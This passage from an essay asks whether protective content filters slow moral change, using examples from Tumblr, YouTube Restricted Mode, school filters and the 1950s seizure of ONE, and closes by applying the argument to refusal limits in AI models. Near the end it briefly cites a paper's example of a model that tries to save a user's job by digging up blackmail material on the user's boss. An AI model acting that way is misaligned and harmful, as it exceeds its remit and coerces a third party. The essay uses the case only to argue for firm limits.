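The quick corrections may have depended on popular creators such as Tyler Oakley, who could embarrass YouTube. A group as unpopular as *ONE*'s readers were in 1954 would have few such allies, and a company might see no error to correct. Mill observed that persecution has generally succeeded except where the dissenters were too strong a party. The documented cases come largely from groups that were already strong enough to be heard, so they can't show how filters treat weaker groups.

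### Whether the speech moved elsewhere

Other sites still offered sexual material after Tumblr's ban, and the videos that Restricted Mode hid remained on YouTube for anyone with the setting off. If people published or watched elsewhere, the filters inconvenienced them but may have had little effect on moral views.

Someone who already wants to read about trans lives may follow a favourite writer to a new site, but someone who has never thought about the subject will not. Mill believed that open argument mostly benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", not the committed people on either side, and speech that survives only on specialist sites loses those bystanders. But movements also need places where supporters can find one another, as LGBTQ users did on Tumblr, and it is unclear how many of them found a replacement.

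Some filters also affected only a small part of an audience. Restricted Mode accounted for 1.5% of YouTube's views in 2017. If the same share of people who wanted to watch Everyone Is Gay used it, and the hidden videos were as popular as the rest, hiding 70% of the channel's videos would have reduced its potential views by about 1% (0.70 × 0.015). Such a loss is serious for pupils who had no other way to watch, but probably too small to change public opinion much.

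### Whether protection was the motive

Other pressures often helped produce the protective rules that the argument blames. Apple and advertisers may have influenced Tumblr's ban, and American schools filter partly to keep a federal subsidy. In the 1950s, the Post Office was concerned with obscenity, but Joyce Murdoch and Deb Price, whose history of gay-rights cases Mauro cites, attribute its interest in *ONE* partly to a federal campaign that treated homosexuals as a national menace.

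When a filter has mixed motives, the remedy depends on what they are, even though the filter hides the same material. Persuading Tumblr's managers that nudity was harmless would have achieved little if Apple controlled the decision. App stores and advertisers can also put pressure on many sites at once, which leaves fewer places to publish the suppressed speech. In Camdenton, the school district blocked more than federal law required, so the law does not fully explain its filtering.

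### Replies to the argument

Some limits on speech help the people who would argue for change. Anderson (2022) calls harassment "toxic discourse" because it poisons truth-seeking, trust and democracy. In one of her examples, a man followed Mia Irizarry around a Chicago park in 2018 and berated her for wearing a shirt with the Puerto Rican flag. Mill, too, thought abuse did the most damage when aimed at the "comparatively defenceless", because it deterred them from stating unpopular views, though he did not want the law to restrain it. A rule that removes threats against trans people may therefore speed up moral change. There is little direct evidence that hiding abuse makes its targets speak more, but the argument is still strong enough to defeat any general claim that protective rules slow moral change, so each rule needs its own assessment.

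Every enforced limit produces some false positives. Tumblr's filter flagged pictures of puppies and patent drawings, and those errors did nothing to delay moral change. The cases support the claim that protective rules can slow moral change only if the errors are concentrated on speech that could change people's minds, such as the accounts of experiencing racism that classifiers have flagged.

A third reply is that restrictions can burden speech without slowing moral change. Suppression can even draw attention to a cause. The Post Office's seizure led to a Supreme Court precedent, and complaints about Restricted Mode pushed YouTube to consult LGBTQ creators. To show that a filter slowed moral change, a researcher would need to know how views would have developed without it. One could survey pupils in similar school districts before and after some of the districts unblocked LGBTQ sites. Any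 difference might be small, because many pupils can also see those sites at home.

The argument also protects speech that its supporters may dislike. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors violated free speech as applied to a licensed therapist, as Boso discusses in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Defenders of conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, could also say that a majority wrongly regards their views as harmful. Mill would have allowed people to argue for any doctrine, however immoral others thought it, but few platforms or schools would accept that.

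Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, offers a way to tell such cases apart without assuming in advance which changes were progress. She would look at how a change came about and have more confidence in one that resulted from learning or from correcting a bias. This works better in hindsight, because a moderator deciding today cannot know which unpopular view people will later regard as progress.

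### What would make the argument stronger

The argument that protective rules can slow moral change would be stronger if people had fewer alternative channels, especially if the same filter ran everywhere. Suppose four sites each wrongly hide 30% of acceptable posts on some subject. If their errors are independent, a post submitted to all four has less than a 1% chance of being hidden on every one (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). If all four use the same filter, the chance is 30%. Each site's false positive rate is the same in both cases, so auditing the sites one at a time would miss the difference. Real filters fall somewhere in between. Rival moderation systems treat many posts differently, but Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found that LGBTQ terms raised scores in all five services they tested.

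The lack of an appeal would also matter, though an ordinary appeal only helps when someone has misapplied the rule, not when the rule itself is bad. *ONE* won because it could challenge the postmaster's decision in court under the First Amendment. The LGBTQ creators who sued YouTube could not rely on the First Amendment because YouTube is a private company. The Oversight Board can criticise Meta's rules, but Meta decides whether to change them.

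Secrecy also makes protest harder. The postmaster told *ONE* that he was withholding the October issue, but a creator may never learn that YouTube is recommending their videos less often.

### From filters to limits on AI systems

Several papers make a similar argument about AI. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warns that a model trained on the language of one period may preserve that period's norms. This could make it harder for groups to reclaim words and hinder movements that use language to shift power. People might also copy the model's language in writing that later models are trained on.

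*ProgressGym* (2024) argues that training a model on people's preferences also teaches it their moral blind spots. It cites the abolition of slavery as an example of the moral progress that has kept societies from locking in their values. The project uses historical text to test whether models can follow changes in values and predict later ones. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further, claiming that any fixed choice of morality "freezes a contingent moral snapshot as if it were universal".

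*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defends built-in limits that make a model refuse requests that violate accepted ethical norms. Its example is a model that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. Blackmail is a good case for a firm limit, since it is hard to imagine a group needing it to win moral recognition. A limit on discussing sexuality with teenagers would be much closer to YouTube's rules in 2017.

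These arguments concern how models acquire values and when they should refuse, so Tumblr and Restricted Mode apply only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable where people's current judgements determine what a model will refuse. But a user can usually still write and publish a text that a chatbot refuses to help with, whereas a filter hides finished speech from its audience.

The connection is more direct when developers use toxicity classifiers to clean language models' training text, and when platforms use language models as filters. A model that misreads reclaimed slurs can then hide posts from their audience.
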